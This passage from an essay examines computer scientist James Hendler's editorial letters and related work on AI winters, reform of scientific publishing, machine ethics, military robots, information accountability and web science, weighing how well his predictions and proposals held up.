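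To show that the warning helped, a historian would need to find a funder who changed plans because of it, then trace that money to work that kept AI growing. Neither Haigh nor Senator mentions such a case. An earlier warning also failed to prevent a winter. In 1984 Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, opened a panel at the main American AI conference by describing how excessive expectations might end in disaster, which some people were already calling an "AI winter". The winter came within a few years. Hendler's three-page letter in a magazine probably had less influence than that panel, so his forecast was most likely just wrong.

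### Fears of a new downturn

Later warnings have not come true either. *Ten Years after ImageNet* asked in October 2022 whether nearly a decade of hype was about to end in a new winter, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month.

Wilson uses Hendler's letter to discuss the current worry about an AI bubble, but thinks Hendler's three conditions are too subjective to say firmly whether they hold today. Wilson advises keeping public expectations realistic and reminding people of successes that researchers may have disowned, such as spam filters and early search engines.

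Two of the conditions look absent in 2026. Companies are eager to call their products AI, and the hardware for the most capable models is extremely expensive. Senator adds that some of the richest companies make this hardware, whereas small firms made much of the specialized hardware of the 1980s. Senator thinks the boom could end in disillusionment, a gradual settling into realistic uses, or an "explosion", where the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world.

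AI shares dropped in the fall of 2026, but that is not in itself an AI winter, because a laboratory loses money only when someone cuts its budget or refuses to invest more. Still, a long slump would probably hurt research more than it would have in 2008, because companies now do much more of the research and some depend on investors to pay for it. Companies could also cut spending much sooner than Hendler's five to ten years.

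Public research money can fall even when private investment is high. During the current boom, thirteen American universities, including MIT and Princeton, sued to stop cuts to research funding, according to the trade publication Electronic Specifier. Other public programs have continued. In August 2026, the University of Maryland announced it was joining a $400 million NSF initiative on AI and nanofabrication.

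## What did he think AI researchers owed society?

Hendler thought researchers should do work that helps people, make it useful to those outside their specialty, and take on some of the career risk of reforming science so that their younger colleagues face less of it. The public texts and abstracts of his letters contain much more about these duties than about harm from AI. He published other people's articles about such harm, which covered machine ethics and robots in war. His own best-developed argument about preventing harm concerns personal data, and he made it outside the magazine.

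### Useful work

In May 2008, an earthquake in Sichuan, China, killed nearly 70,000 people. In *Why It Matters*, that summer's letter, Hendler and Bao (2008) used the earthquake to illustrate how computer science "can make a real difference in the world". The abstract does not specify the technology, but the index terms are AI, the internet and the Semantic Web, so Hendler and Bao probably meant tools for sharing information online.

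According to dblp, the same issue also had an article on planning emergency logistics for severe disasters, and other issues that year covered evacuation, where to put health resources, and how to coordinate ambulances. Work like this shows that AI methods suit such problems. Whether they help in a real disaster also depends on whether a rescue service adopts them.

There is little public evidence that three other letters pass a verdict on AI's place in society, though their titles suggest one. In *The Dark Side of the Semantic Web*, Hendler only drew AI researchers' attention to work outside their field. In the title of his farewell letter, *Why Do We Need Intelligent Systems?*, "Intelligent Systems" refers to the magazine. For *We've Come a Long Way, Maybe* (Hendler, 2008), the bibliographies give only a title and two page numbers.

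### Duties within science

Hendler's *Reinventing Academic Publishing*, a series of three letters from 2007 and 2008, is much more explicit about what researchers should do. It starts from his and Berners-Lee's 2001 prediction in *Nature* that separate journals for medicine and bioinformatics would one day seem as out of date as print. Hendler expected many of the next generation's key discoveries to need several disciplines. But scientists still mostly published in their own field's journals, where specialists from that field reviewed their work. Moving journals online had made papers easier to obtain, but people from other fields still had trouble finding them because each field has its own jargon for similar things.

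The shared web addresses from Hendler's elephant example are one possible remedy. Davis explained that whoever creates such a name can put a definition at its address, which others can read before deciding whether to use the name or create their own. If two fields linked their terms this way, a search could find relevant work in both.

Hendler's main proposal in *Reinventing Academic Publishing, Part 2* (2007) was the overlay journal, a site that links to papers published elsewhere on a theme spanning several fields. Leslie Carr at the University of Southampton was creating one where anyone could submit a paper, whether or not they had written it. The submitter would link to the paper, suggest a place for it in an evolving hierarchy of topics, and comment on why it was worth including. For groups too small to run a journal, Hendler suggested something like Twine, a social network where members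 shared information about a topic. He also wanted writing software to help authors add machine-readable labels to their text and to give them something in return, such as suggested references.

Young scientists knew these tools best but also had the most to lose by using them. At a meeting at Google in August 2007, two postdoctoral researchers led a session called "Culture of Fear". They asked, for example, how a blogger could get credit for information that helped a competing laboratory publish first. Hendler therefore wanted senior scientists to use the tools first, so that junior colleagues could follow "without fear of retribution". He cited Tim Finin, who had brought bloggers to the main American AI conference. Hendler thought that waiting for young scientists to become leaders would take too long in a world "needing the help of scientists for our very existence".

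This is a fair way to divide the risk, since a professor with a permanent job loses little if a blog turns out to be a waste of time. But a professor's blog does not change what a hiring committee counts. Alex Palazzo, one of the two session leaders, made a similar objection to journals that publish papers after minimal review and measure their value later. He thought scientists were unlikely to risk publishing in them until the scientific establishment agreed that such measures were useful for judging people.

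Hendler had some sympathy with the establishment. In *Avoiding Rejection*, he had advised authors on getting a paper accepted, and he still valued peer review as a filter, though he acknowledged complaints that it delayed new ideas. In the third letter on publishing, he hoped senior scientists would reward young ones for experimenting, but said change was inevitable either way. If so, the senior scientists' choice would mainly affect how soon change came and how hard it was on the people who started it.

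Some of the change did happen. *Discrete Analysis*, an overlay journal for mathematics launched in 2016, reviews papers and links to them on a public preprint server. Its founders adopted Hendler's format but not his purpose, since it serves only one discipline. Twine closed in 2010. Hendler kept working on the problem, and dblp's list of his publications includes "A Journal for Human and Machine", a 2019 article in the first issue of *Data Intelligence*.

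### Machine ethics

The magazine's July/August 2006 issue had eight articles on machine ethics. In their *Guest Editors' Introduction*, Anderson and Anderson (2006) described the aim as a machine that follows an acceptable ethical principle, or set of principles, when deciding what to do. They expected ethicists to continue moving toward a consensus about how to behave in dilemmas, and thought the job of machine ethics was to codify the results.

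This plan's weak point is the consensus. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed academic philosophers in 2020, no more than about 40% supported any one of the three main families of moral theory. Philosophers can still agree on many particular cases without agreeing on theory, so the plan is more realistic for a machine with a narrow job, such as reminding patients to take medicine, than for one that must handle any situation.

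Others in the issue depended less on agreement. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argued in *Why Machine Ethics?* that machine ethics was already urgent because existing robots and software agents routinely violated ethical standards. They mentioned the fear that a superior AI might take over humanity, but the problem they described did not depend on it. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth, pointed out that designers can make a machine behave well without giving it any ethical concepts. A cash machine that pays out the right amount acts honestly without having any concept of honesty. Moor distinguished such machines from ones that would represent ethical considerations explicitly and reason about them.

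Developers of large language models now use a version of the explicit approach. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models with a written document of values and principles. It did not wait for philosophers to agree, and it leaves much more to the model's judgment than the rule-based methods common in 2006 allowed.

### Robots in war

The issue with the earthquake letter also had an essay, *Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom*, by Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield. Sharkey (2008) wrote that the US military had more than 4,000 ground robots in Iraq. Most disposed of bombs, but some were armed, and semi-autonomous aircraft carried Hellfire missiles. A human still took part in every decision to use lethal force. After examining published military plans, Sharkey warned that the military might let unmanned systems make those decisions in the near to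 medium term.

*The grim reality of robots at war* (Sharkey, 2008), a newsletter article from that winter, called for international discussion and legislation on "how, where and when" armies could use autonomous robots. The next year Sharkey helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign for such limits.

That Hendler printed the essay is not evidence that he agreed with it. He had worked for DARPA and advised the US Air Force. The same issue had articles on forecasting how groups behave and on including "warfare's human dimension" in models and games, as well as an obituary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote an early chatbot and became one of AI's best-known critics. Since Hendler published all of these, he probably thought readers should know about the dispute, but he could have held almost any view of armed robots. The machine ethics issue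 is even weaker evidence of his opinions, because it had guest editors.

### Rules on the use of data

Hendler co-wrote an article about preventing harm, *Information Accountability*, with Daniel Weitzner, Berners-Lee and three other computer scientists. It appeared in the June 2008 issue of Communications of the ACM. They thought debates about privacy had focused too much on restricting who can see information. Once information is online, people can easily copy it, and programs can work out private facts by combining public ones. They wanted the law and the web's design to pay more attention to how people use information.

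One of their examples is a mother whose young child has a serious chronic illness. She buys books about the illness online and joins a support forum for parents. Later she applies for a job, does not get it, and suspects that the employer found these traces and worried about the cost of her family's health care. Better passwords would not have helped much, because she had reasons to share the information. A rule against using such information in hiring would apply however the employer got it.

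To make such rules enforceable, the authors proposed three additions to computer systems:

- logs that record how an organization has used data
- rules about permitted uses, written in a form that programs can process
- software that compares the logs with the rules and identifies possible violations

The second and third draw on the Semantic Web. The general approach was older. The authors compared it to American credit-reporting law, which lets agencies collect a great deal of information about people but limits how others may use that information and allows people to correct mistakes.

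One objection is that accountability starts after the harm. The mother has already lost the job, and she must find out why before she can complain. An employer who means to break the law can look at her forum posts on a personal phone, leaving nothing in the company's logs. The logs also create a new privacy problem, since a full record of how organizations have used someone's data may reveal a lot about that person.

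In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the maker of a personality quiz passed data on up to 87 million people to a political consulting firm, although Facebook's rules prohibited this. Facebook learned of it in 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but most of the public heard about it only in 2018. The rule did little when nobody could check what happened to the data, which supports the case for logs. But those logs would have had to follow the data into another company. Preventing the quiz from collecting data about its users' friends, who had never taken it, would have been simpler and would have prevented most of the harm. Facebook had largely ended that kind of access by 2015.

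So rules on use are a valuable addition to limits on access, especially for information that is already public or that people need to share, but a poor replacement for them. Hendler seems to have held a similar view. In *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, a 2011 conference paper with Weitzner and three others, he treated accountability as a complement to prevention and discussed whether "deterrence" might be a better name for the goal.

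### Later work and AI risk

Hendler's interest in the social effects of computing grew after he left the magazine. He and colleagues including Wendy Hall and Berners-Lee had begun promoting web science, the study of the web as both a technology and a social system. Its premise is that small design choices can have large effects once millions of people use a system, and that engineers cannot predict these effects without help from the social sciences. Hendler, Hall and Noshir Contractor returned to the subject in 2018 with *Web Science: Now More Than Ever*, in the magazine *Computer*.

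dblp also lists some of the research he did in this spirit. He worked on making US government data easier to use, on conspiracy theories on Reddit and Parler, and on whether language models can predict mental health problems from what people write online. The last of these illustrates why he and Weitzner's group cared about use. The same prediction could help a doctor offer treatment or help an insurer avoid a customer.

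His opinion pieces about AI itself include *To Serve AI (It's a Cookbook)*, published in *AI Magazine* in 2018, and a 2023 letter to *Science* about AI that writes code. The first title is a joking reference to a 1962 episode of *The Twilight Zone*, in which aliens promise to help humanity and leave behind a book called *To Serve Man*, which turns out to be a cookbook.

Hendler has also chaired the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society. In June 2020 the committee called on governments and companies to suspend uses of facial recognition that could foreseeably violate people's rights, because it considered the technology not yet reliable or fair enough. Committee members reach such positions by discussion and compromise, so the statement is not a good guide to what any one of them would have written alone. *Information Accountability*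 is better evidence of Hendler's own view of regulation, although he wrote it with five coauthors.

None of the public abstracts of his letters discusses whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The abstract of *I'm Sorry, Dave...* comes closest, but he used the two films there only to measure AI's progress. He and Alice Mulvehill addressed the subject more directly in their book *Social Machines* (2016). They criticized both utopian and dystopian predictions about AI and focused mostly on how people and machines could work together.
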